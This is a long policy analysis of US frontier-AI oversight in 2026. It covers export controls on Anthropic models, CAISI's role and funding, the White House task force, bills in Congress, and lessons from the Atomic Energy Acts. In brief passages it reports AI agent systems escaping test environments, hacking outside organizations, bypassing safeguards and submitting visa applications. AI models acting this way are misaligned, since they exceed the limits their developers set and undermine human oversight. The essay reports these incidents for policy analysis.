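Some people suspected the decision was retaliation for the dispute with the Pentagon. Rasser thought an observer could reasonably see personal animosity in it, though his own argument did not depend on that. The government's treatment of OpenAI later that month suggests that concern about hacking was at least part of the motive.

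Lutnick relented in stages. He let Mythos return on a limited basis in late June, after writing that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Rasser says Fable 5 returned to the public on June 30, 18 days after the letter, while other accounts give July 1.

The episode suggests that civilian oversight is not necessarily gentler or more open than military oversight. Lutnick did not publish his letter, and his order took effect without a hearing or a stated standard for lifting it. The Pentagon's designation had at least required a written finding and notice to Congress.

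### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

In June the White House also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of its newest model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to release it in stages, starting with government-approved partners, but said this approach was not sustainable. The request was formally voluntary, and Trump had said earlier that month that he was not requiring preclearance. But OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, because it had just seen what Commerce could do to a competitor.

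Sacks objected publicly, writing that Trump had been right to favor innovation and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, also thought the government was damaging the American AI market. Both companies' models eventually reached the public.

In July OpenAI disclosed that a system of AI agents had escaped from its test environment and hacked another organization. Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar incidents. These failures happened while the companies were testing their own systems. The review under the order may start too late to prevent such accidents, because it begins at most 30 days before outsiders receive a model.

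The order had set August 1 as the deadline for the benchmark and the voluntary framework. On August 3 the White House said the framework was final, but it did not release it, describe the measurements or say when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Two days later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that members of Congress had criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

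The administration could have kept the benchmark's test questions classified and still published who reviews a model under the framework, how long the review takes and how a developer can dispute the result. People who spoke anonymously to Gold said even the companies were unsure which models the framework covered. A White House official told her that the administration was still working with industry on how to carry it out.

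The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the National Cyber Director's office later refused to hand over key documents anyway.

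## White House control and the bills in Congress, September to December 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the White House began dealing more directly with AI companies but still kept its testing framework secret. On September 29 Trump hosted leading AI executives for lunch, ordered the government to call their technology "super intelligence" and announced a voluntary safety accord with them. On October 4 he created a White House task force to coordinate AI policy. CAISI still had no permanent director and no basis in law.

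### The order on "super intelligence"

Trump had tried out the new name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), he told agencies to use the term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. By the next afternoon, NIST, the standards agency, had retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017).

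The order changed very little in law. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, explains that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. Agencies do not have to rewrite old regulations or contracts. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days, until November 28, to propose a definition for Congress and to say whether it should replace the statutory one.

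AI companies use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that would surpass people in nearly every field. The order defines the word so broadly that it includes spam filters. This could complicate oversight, because most proposals depend on separating a few very capable models from everything else. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Under the order's definition, that would ban almost all AI, not just a kind of system that may not exist yet. Congress can write its own definition into a bill, so the two meanings are more likely to cause confusion than a bad law.

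The new term has not spread far beyond the executive branch. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said on December 1 that Congress would reserve "SI" for models close to what the industry means by the term. Giella found that federal agencies had mostly complied, but that some, including the State and Energy departments, used both terms on the same page.

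### The accord with the companies

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). ABC News reported that, by November, the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises.

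It is not even clear which companies made the pledges. Stanciuc reports that Trump posted two pages of the order with the signatures of six technology leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) links to a later report that Zuckerberg, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord. The two reports may concern different documents. If the later one is right, three of the largest companies in the field have not made the pledge.

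### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force that Trump announced on October 4. He leads it with Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also take part. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

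Trump said the task force would keep the United States ahead in AI and improve Americans' lives. It would consult consumers, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to the Associated Press. He did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out. One of its aims was to prevent too much regulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), which also says the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

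The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. According to Stan, this started the 120-day period, so the report is due around February 12, 2027.

At the same meeting, the group agreed to commission a separate report from the president's council of science advisers. The report will cover three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability". Its scope is much broader than that of the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409, which measures only hacking ability. The group did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

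The leaders have divided up some of the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This is awkward for Anthropic because Michael wrote the memo that justified calling the company a supply-chain risk. A reporting system works best when companies disclose problems quickly, but Anthropic could reasonably fear that the Pentagon would use its reports against it in court or in a contract dispute. Companies would probably report more freely to an official with no role in military purchasing.

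The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders have already warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They cited no rule against such conduct, and the accord is voluntary. The threat is still credible, because in June the Commerce Department used export controls to take two models off the market within days.

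### Intelligence, civilian or presidential control

Clayton's role as chair and the division of work make the task force look like an intelligence body. Cairncross proposed in May putting an AI evaluation center in the intelligence director's office, and he now runs the accord group with that director. A Pentagon official is designing the warning system. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which had argued against giving the intelligence agencies the lead. The security side seems to have gained influence since the spring.

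But an intelligence director cannot fine an AI company or take it to court, so Clayton will usually need a civilian agency to punish a developer. Gold reported that the task force is relying on current law, and civilian agencies enforce most of the law that applies to companies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. The Justice Department has published guidance on AI compliance for corporations, which Giella attributes to the task force.

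The arrangement is best described as presidential control. Trump created the task force with a social media post, chose its leaders and can disband it at any time. The Senate confirmed Clayton to run the intelligence community, but Congress did not vote on giving him oversight of AI companies. Ferguson's membership does not make the group more independent, because the Supreme Court ruled in June that the president may remove members of Ferguson's commission at will.

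The agencies had spent the spring and summer fighting over who should test models, and a group that answers directly to the president can settle such disputes. The danger is that policy will depend on who has his attention. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, an AI policy publication that favors a stronger CAISI, describes the June decision on Anthropic's models as the outcome of a contest for influence among Wiles, Bessent, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently mattered less than the others.

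In the defense act of December 2025, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must meet every quarter, develop policies for adopting AI, and study advanced AI's likely course, its risks and adversaries' progress, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Its report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027, about two weeks before the task force's. The committee does not oversee AI companies, so it does not compete with CAISI, the government's civilian tester. Congress has now legislated for this Pentagon committee and for an AI security center at the NSA, but has not passed a law for CAISI.

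### CAISI in November

The September order explains the words "Super Intelligence" in CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It does not explain why "innovation" now comes before "standards", though that change fits Lutnick's view of the office's purpose.

In November, NIST director Arvind Raman was still also serving as acting director of CAISI. CAISI reports to the NIST director, so Raman was in effect supervising himself. CAISI was still testing models but not publishing evaluations.

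ABC News reported on November 8 that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two anonymous former officials and does not say which office made the request. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. The account is plausible because the White House had already intervened in the choice of CAISI's director and in what CAISI could publish.

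#### Money and staff

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because they count different things. ABC News gives $10 million a year, the amount Congress appropriates. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026 because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. Egan and colleagues estimated $10 million to $20 million for the 2025 fiscal year. For planning, $10 million is probably the best figure, since an office cannot easily hire permanent staff with a two-year loan.

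The comparisons with Britain look inconsistent for the same reason. ABC News says CAISI's British counterpart gets about eight times as much money as CAISI, while Transformer says it gets almost six times as much. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and six times $15 million is $90 million. Britain's planned budget of $88 million is between the two.

The staff figures agree more closely. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. CNN's sources gave a similar ratio and put CAISI at about 30 people. ABC News mentions departures but gives no number, so CAISI may be smaller now.

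#### Independence and influence

Critics of the informal arrangement fear that the White House could politicize judgments about cyberattacks and biological weapons, or that officials could soften CAISI's findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told ABC News she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such jobs. Others said that working more closely with Trump's staff could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

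Some evidence supports the argument about prominence. CAISI did not have much influence in June, even though it has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before Lutnick restricted it, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. Neither appears to have affected the decision. When Commerce later restored access, the pressure came from Bessent and Wiles.

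Britain's testing institute has close links to the head of government, as its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute has no direct regulatory powers, but according to Transformer, it has more influence across its government than CAISI has. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their summer models list several weaknesses that the British testers found and none that CAISI found. This comparison may be unfair to CAISI, because companies choose which findings to disclose, and in 2025 both credited American government testers with useful discoveries. Britain also spends far more on its testers, so Leung's second job may explain only a small part of the difference.

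The critics have the better argument as long as CAISI publishes nothing. If a White House official got a finding softened, nobody outside the government could compare the two versions. The arrangement is also informal, so no written rule limits what officials may ask for. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes vehicles, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. A manufacturer that lobbied to change a crash rating would have to explain away the published data.

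The hoped-for money had not arrived by November, and the White House cannot provide much of it without Congress. The industry might not object to a larger budget, since by August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more funding and support.

### The proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to strengthen CAISI. The two bills in the table stood where it shows in mid-July.

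| Proposal | Authority | Money | Independence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Writes CAISI's current duties into law | $20 million | Only Congress could abolish the office; a study of leaving NIST | Marked up by the House Science Committee in late June |
| Great American AI Act | CAISI licenses and oversees auditors of AI models | $100 million | Separate from NIST but still in Commerce | Discussion draft, not introduced |
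| Move to Energy, War or State | Not specified | Not specified | Separate from Commerce | Some lawmakers have discussed it |
| Cantwell–Rounds letter | None | Enough to keep pace with frontier models | Outside testers complement the government's | Sent October 13 |

#### The AI Security and Innovation Act

This is the most modest of the proposals. It would put CAISI's current duties into law but would not require developers to submit models or follow CAISI's advice.

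Some lawmakers wanted to authorize closer to $100 million, but a procedural rule stopped them. A bill may not allocate more to an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and that ceiling was $20 million. That amount would double CAISI's annual appropriation but would be only a third more than CAISI has in 2026 with the loan. Congress would also have to appropriate the money separately. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, expected the office to do much the same work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

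The bill's main benefit would be stability, because a president could no longer close the office without Congress. That might make talented people more willing to join. The bill would do much less to protect the staff from political pressure. They would still work for a Commerce Secretary whom the president can dismiss, and the White House could still ask them for informal reports. A requirement to publish test results, except for dangerous details, would address the critics' worry more directly than a permanent office or a larger budget.

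#### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a much more ambitious bill. It would take CAISI out of NIST and have it license "independent verification organizations", which would audit AI models. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

This would give CAISI its first real regulatory role, though an indirect one. CAISI could set the standard for auditors but could not stop a company from releasing a model that had failed an audit. The role might also strain its relations with developers, which now show it unreleased models voluntarily. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024 would have avoided this problem by keeping regulation and testing in separate offices.

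The draft also contained a provision to override state AI laws, which was too broad for most Democrats. According to Transformer, this left the bill with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Obernolte and Trahan tried to pass parts of it separately. Transformer wrote that lawmakers might return to the section on CAISI after the midterm elections.

#### Where to put the office

The AI Security and Innovation Act would require a study of whether CAISI should move from NIST to another office in the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within the department. The study would also examine whether CAISI needs more authority and money. It would not commit anyone to making changes, but it would require Congress to consider the question again.

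Some lawmakers have privately discussed taking CAISI out of Commerce, according to two people who spoke to Transformer about talks in the House Science Committee. They worry that a department whose mission is economic growth may not always want to hear that a profitable product is dangerous. Lutnick's triumphant 2025 announcement of CAISI's DeepSeek results lends that worry some support.

Moving CAISI to the Energy Department would keep the testers in a civilian department, one that has national security facilities and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Department of War knows how the armed forces use AI, but moving CAISI there would make a civilian tester part of a security agency. Anthropic would then have to bring its unreleased models to a department it is suing. The State Department's diplomatic expertise would help with international agreements but much less with testing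 models. Transformer did not expect CAISI to leave NIST soon, let alone Commerce.

#### The Cantwell–Rounds letter

On October 13 Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Clayton and Kratsios about AI safety. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, the senators wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments, bypassed safeguards or taken other unexpected actions.

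The senators asked the administration to give CAISI the budget and expertise to keep up with frontier models. They wanted CAISI, the Energy Department and its laboratories, and "other appropriate federal facilities" to be able to test models independently for serious national security risks. Qualified outside testers would add to the government's work. The senators also called for auditing and AI tools that defend computer systems.

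The letter has no legal force, but it shows that a Republican who works on military cybersecurity wants a strong civilian tester. The senators sought help for a Commerce Department office, but they wrote to the intelligence director and the president's science adviser instead of the Commerce Secretary.

Bullock thought that Congress might do nothing for a while and then act quickly after "some scary thing happens". The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, about six weeks before the Super Intelligence Force's report is due. Any bill that has not passed before Congress ends will expire, including the Hawley–Blumenthal proposal for testing by the Energy Department, and the sponsors would have to introduce their bills again.

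## How far the atomic precedent fits AI

In 1946 Congress decided which part of the government should hold plants, materials and secrets that the government already owned. But companies build, own and sell frontier AI. To follow the precedent, Congress would first have to decide how much power the government should have over these companies, and then which part of the government should use it.

| | Atomic energy, 1946 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
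|---|---|---|
| Owner | The Army, then the Atomic Energy Commission | Private companies |
| Critical inputs | Uranium-235 and plutonium from government plants | Commercially sold chips, data and training methods |
| Civilian uses | Research and medicine, but no power plants yet | Ordinary products in most industries |
| Experts | Mostly people from the government's wartime project | Mostly employees of the companies |
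| Foreign rivals | No other country had the bomb | Chinese developers are close behind in some skills |
| Evidence of danger | Two destroyed cities | Proven hacking ability, with wider risks in dispute |

### Ownership and legal power

The government has a smaller role in building AI than it had in building the atomic bomb. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at less than $50 billion, presumably in today's money, and investment in AI data centers at more than $400 billion. Several participants disliked Washington's habit of using the Manhattan Project as the model for AI. They argued that the government cannot manage the problem through central secrecy or direct control because it is not the main builder this time.

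The U.S. government, for example, was only one of the testers to which Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

Copying the 1946 Act literally would mean the government taking ownership of the models, and probably of the data centers too. The Atomic Energy Commission could become the sole owner of fissionable material fairly cheaply because few people outside the government had any. To take over AI models now, the government would have to compensate some of the most valuable companies in the world.

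The government would still need a new law to regulate AI without owning it. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that no existing agency has clear authority to license frontier models. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency regulates a matter of major economic or political importance, and since 2024 judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of its powers. NIST can write voluntary standards but cannot punish anyone for ignoring them. The Defense Production Act helps the government obtain supplies for defense, which is a poor basis for keeping a product off the market.

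Mark and Scher seem to have underestimated what officials could do in practice with old laws. Nine months after they wrote, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. But an Anthropic customer has sued over the order, the kind of challenge Mark and Scher had predicted.

Private ownership of frontier AI is the best reason not to copy the Atomic Energy Commission. But it offers little help in choosing between civilian and security agencies, because the NSA has no general power to license AI developers either.

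### Materials and copies

Only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a nuclear weapon, as Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace notes in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists report. International inspectors can define a "significant quantity" of each material and check that none is missing. Nobody can specify an equivalent amount of computing power for AI, because a model's abilities also depend on its data, design and training methods.

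In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that the inputs to frontier AI are scarce and easy to detect. He writes that each of the specialized goods on the international nuclear export list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. He expected that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computing power as OpenAI's GPT-4 and draw 5 gigawatts, which would be hard for a company to hide because it is roughly the output of the largest nuclear power stations. Belfield concedes that his proposals would lose much of their appeal if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

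Belfield is mostly right about training a model, but his argument does not help much once the model exists. A finished model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy. Whoever held a bomb kept it from everyone else, but a government agency could hold a model's weights while others had copies of them.

A civilian office can test an AI model while the armed forces use their own copy, so civilian testing need not delay them. This weakens one of the military's best arguments from the 1940s, that civilian custody of atomic bombs could cause a delay in a sudden war.

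Copying also makes some mistakes permanent, because no agency can recall a model's weights once a developer publishes them. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that the government's voluntary testing framework did not cover these "open-weight" models in August 2026, although its sources said officials might add them later.

### Civilian uses, speed and expertise

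A government monopoly on atomic energy took little away from the public at first, because the first large American nuclear power plant did not open until 1957. A similar monopoly on AI would interrupt products that people already use at work and at home. Most of the companies and institutions that need to know whether a model is safe are also civilian, which is a good reason to assign testing to an agency that deals with them regularly and can tell them what it finds.

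The pace of AI development is a problem for any regulator, especially an ordinary civilian one. Under the usual procedure, as Mark and Scher describe it, the White House budget office can take 90 days to review a proposed rule. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 for a complex rule, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps alone can take seven or eight months. An agency that wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions needs a separate approval, which Mark and Scher say can take 208 days. The steps they list add up to 268 days, because their total leaves out the budget office's final review.

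Rules about military or foreign affairs functions are exempt from public comment. This might let a security agency act faster, but Congress could give a civilian regulator the same exemption, as Mark and Scher want. The exemption would reduce outside criticism, which NIST's experience with Dual_EC_DRBG suggests is valuable, since two Microsoft researchers explained the flaw six years before NIST acted on it.

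The distribution of expertise also favors a civilian agency. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories and contracts, and many of the people who knew how to make a bomb. Most AI experts, by contrast, work for companies. An office has a considerable advantage if it can hire them without waiting long for security clearances and can discuss its methods with those it cannot hire. A secretive office would still need outside help, because AI developers often know little about military operations and officials often know little about AI. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting called this a translation problem.

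### Foreign rivals and uncertain dangers

Secrecy did not preserve the American monopoly on the bomb, which ended three years after Congress passed the 1946 Act. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) discusses work by Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies had undermined the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concluded that even an AI project guarded like Los Alamos would leak its main ideas and that its rivals would stay close behind.

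Foreign competition supports a limited role for the security agencies. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company's defenses were likely to stop cybercrime gangs or malicious employees, let alone a foreign intelligence service. An agency that studies foreign hackers could help companies protect their models, but it would not need to set the threshold for special handling or control the test results.

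The danger was also clearer in 1946. Everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city, even if they disagreed about how to prevent a war. Panda thinks AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment". It might spread gradually, as electricity did, with no single event that settles the argument about its risks.

The evidence has become stronger since he wrote. According to The Daily Signal, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, counted 17,600 hacking actions that a pair of OpenAI's models took online in mid-July 2026, over less than a week. The risk from hacking is now hard to dismiss as speculative. The larger fears, such as a permanent loss of human control, remain much more uncertain.

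Testing methods are also immature. A model can be very good at one task and surprisingly bad at a similar one, so an AI tester has to do research as well as apply a fixed measure. Research improves when outsiders can find its mistakes, which is probably the best technical argument for a civilian agency. The argument holds only if the agency publishes its methods, and CAISI had stopped publishing evaluations by November 2026.

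### The Act as a model for controlling AI research

Mark and Scher consider two kinds of control. The first is licensing, under which a company would need approval before it released a model, and perhaps before it trained one. Their examples are the agencies that license aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. The second, more unusual kind is making some AI research secret, and their example is the Atomic Energy Act.

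The Act appeals to supporters of a similar law for AI because Restricted Data is secret whoever produces it. Such a law could therefore cover a company's laboratory or a university department without an official having to read each paper first. The Act also provides a way to release information. In 1954 Congress made this easier by letting the Atomic Energy Commission declassify data that could be published without "undue risk" to the common defense and security.

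*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also cites the 1946 Act in support of a treaty that would restrict some AI research and ban some. It proposes a permanent office to decide which research the rules cover.

That office would have a harder job than the Atomic Energy Commission had. The definition of Restricted Data is broad, but a physicist can usually tell whether a paper falls under it. AI research has no such boundary, because a training method that improves a model's translations may also make it better at hacking.

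There is also little evidence that secrecy would work. Mark and Scher note that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, that nine countries have them, and that no terrorist group is known to have one. They concede that the Act's contribution may have been indirect. According to Panda, efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have focused more on controlling material than on keeping secrets. Someone who learns a secret bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, but the computing power needed to use a secret training method is on sale, though expensive.

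#### Free speech

Research secrecy would be the harder of the two policies to defend under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects the algorithms people write to train a model, because engineers read and discuss them, but probably not the model's weights, because they instruct a machine. They base this partly on a 1990s dispute over encryption software, in which the courts treated human-readable code as expression. The Supreme Court has never decided the question.

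Courts presume that an order to stop someone from publishing, called a "prior restraint", is unconstitutional. To overcome this, the government must show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. Mark and Scher doubted in 2025 that officials could show this for AI, because no model had yet caused destruction on that scale. The incidents of 2026 would help the government in a case about hacking techniques, but less in one about a general training method, whose harmful use might be years away.

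Licensing is easier to defend. Courts have accepted it even for protected speech if the standards are clear, the agency decides promptly, the applicant can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. The government's arrangements in 2026 would be a bad starting point for a compulsory system under these tests, because a company could not easily challenge a secret threshold and the export order against Anthropic set no public standard for lifting it.

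### The *Progressive* case

One court has ruled directly on whether the government can stop a private citizen from publishing Restricted Data. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Energy Department an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked officials to check its accuracy. The author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had relied on interviews and public sources. The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

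On March 26, 1979, Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin ordered *The Progressive* not to publish the technical sections of its article on the hydrogen bomb (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*). He found that the article contained important ideas that were not public, even though some of its facts were. He did not think anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from it without a large industry and many scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner.

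Warren then reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that mistake, while wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war. People who want strict controls on AI often reason the same way. The weakness of this argument is that a terrible enough outcome, however unlikely, can justify almost any restriction unless the judge also asks how much the publication would raise the risk.

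The order did not keep the information secret for long. At a closed hearing in June in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, the magazine's lawyers argued that two government reports with similar information had been on open shelves at the Los Alamos library. Warren refused to lift the order. In September another Wisconsin newspaper published a letter describing how the bomb worked, and the government dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1, and the magazine printed Morland's article in November.

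The case established very little law. Warren held that the Act was not too vague, that it applied to a journalist who had worked out the information for himself, and that "communicating" Restricted Data included publishing it in a magazine. James Goodale disputed the last point in the New York Law Journal, arguing that national security laws usually treat communicating and publishing as different acts. No higher court decided who was right. Warren's ruling was a temporary order made before any trial, and it does not bind other judges.

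The most useful lesson for AI may be the practical one that a lawsuit can confirm sensitive information. By suing, the government told the world that Morland's design was substantially correct, as a group of scientists at government laboratories complained at the time. A lawsuit over a model's description of a bomb would give the same confirmation to anyone who had already saved the answer.

### Restricted Data in an AI model

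The Atomic Energy Act may already apply to some AI models. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that if a model explains how to build a nuclear weapon, its developer may be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model put the answer together from public sources. The Secretary of Energy could subpoena the developer to find out, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop the release.

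Zhang and Henderson distinguish between open and closed models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. If users can download the model and extract the information, the weights themselves might become Restricted Data as soon as training puts the information in them, and publishing them could be a crime.

A developer's criminal liability would depend partly on what it had reason to believe. If a company had publicly warned about nuclear risks from its models, a prosecutor might use the warning as evidence against it. Companies could respond by saying less about risks that a testing agency needs to know about.

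Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" that a developer would be liable for such an output, but this seems too confident. They rely heavily on Warren's ruling, but Morland knew exactly what he wanted to publish, while a developer may not know what its model can explain until someone asks the right question. A court could reasonably decide that this is not the kind of disclosure Congress meant to punish.

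#### State laws and outside testers

The Act could also limit how states regulate AI. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable if their models helped cause mass casualties with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson think federal law might have blocked the nuclear part anyway, because the Atomic Energy Act already covers nuclear information and does not expressly leave room for state rules. The same argument would not apply to state rules on hacking or biological weapons, which the Act does not cover.

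The more immediate problem is that outside testers without a clearance can ask a model to design a bomb but usually cannot tell whether the answer is correct. If it is, the tester now has Restricted Data. A good-faith tester would probably lack the state of mind required for a crime, but publishing the answer to prove that the model was dangerous would be risky. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for them. They write that private conversations with officials may be enough for a few large companies, but not for the smaller ones that will soon have similar models.

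Testing AI models for knowledge of nuclear weapons therefore requires people with clearances, but not the Department of War. The Energy Department inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's power to decide what is Restricted Data. In this one field, a civilian agency already has strong legal powers over what an AI model may reveal, and its laboratories can judge whether the model's answers are right.

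### The argument for 1954

In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies recommend the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as a better precedent for AI than the 1946 Act. The 1954 Act let private companies build and own reactors under a single federal regulator. De La Bruyère and Picarsic credit it with helping the United States to lead safely in both civilian and military nuclear technology. They argue that the country needs clear central rules that encourage companies to develop AI because it has a great power as its rival.

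The 1954 Act matches the present ownership of AI much better. A regulator could license companies without owning their products, and could divide its approval into stages. A nuclear company traditionally needed a permit to build a reactor and a license to operate it. Belfield suggests a similar sequence for AI, in which developers would first notify the government of a large training run, later submit a risk assessment before starting one, and eventually need permission to release a high-risk model. Governments could withhold advanced chips from companies that refused to comply, which would give them some of the leverage the commission had over power companies while it owned the fuel.

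De La Bruyère and Picarsic give the Atomic Energy Commission too much credit on safety, because its promotion of reactors made it a poor judge of their risks. To avoid the same problem, Congress would have to keep an AI regulator separate from the offices that promote the industry.

In 1954, companies had no nuclear industry to lose, so even a strict license let them do something new. AI companies can already release their models without a license and would see the same rule as a loss. A law modeled on the 1954 one would therefore face more opposition from industry than the original did.

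The 1954 Act opened reactors to private companies but left weapons under the arrangements of 1946, so it did not settle whether civilians or soldiers should control the military side. For AI, it is a better guide to regulating companies than to dividing work between NIST and the NSA.

### How researchers use the nuclear comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early years of atomic energy, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. She found that researchers often use the comparison for purposes that do not require the two technologies to be very similar.

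One use of the atomic precedent is to borrow concepts. Some writers, for example, have adapted the theory of nuclear deterrence to ask whether countries could deter each other from racing to build superintelligence by threatening sabotage. A second is to learn from failures. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. The plan also illustrates a third use, making ambitious ideas respectable. Governments seriously discussed giving up national control of the most powerful weapon in the world, so a proposal to share control of AI is at least not unprecedented.

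The comparison works worst as a blueprint. Many authors have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material, but most of the analyses Hatz reviewed stress how hard it would be to monitor software the same way. Scholars also tend to reject the popular label "arms race" for AI as a whole, because most AI is not a weapon.

Hatz's defense of the analogy is persuasive, but her sample favors it. She left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so her sample would exclude a historian who studied the nuclear case and decided it offered no lesson. The works she reviewed also acknowledge that one historical case cannot show what would have happened under a different policy.

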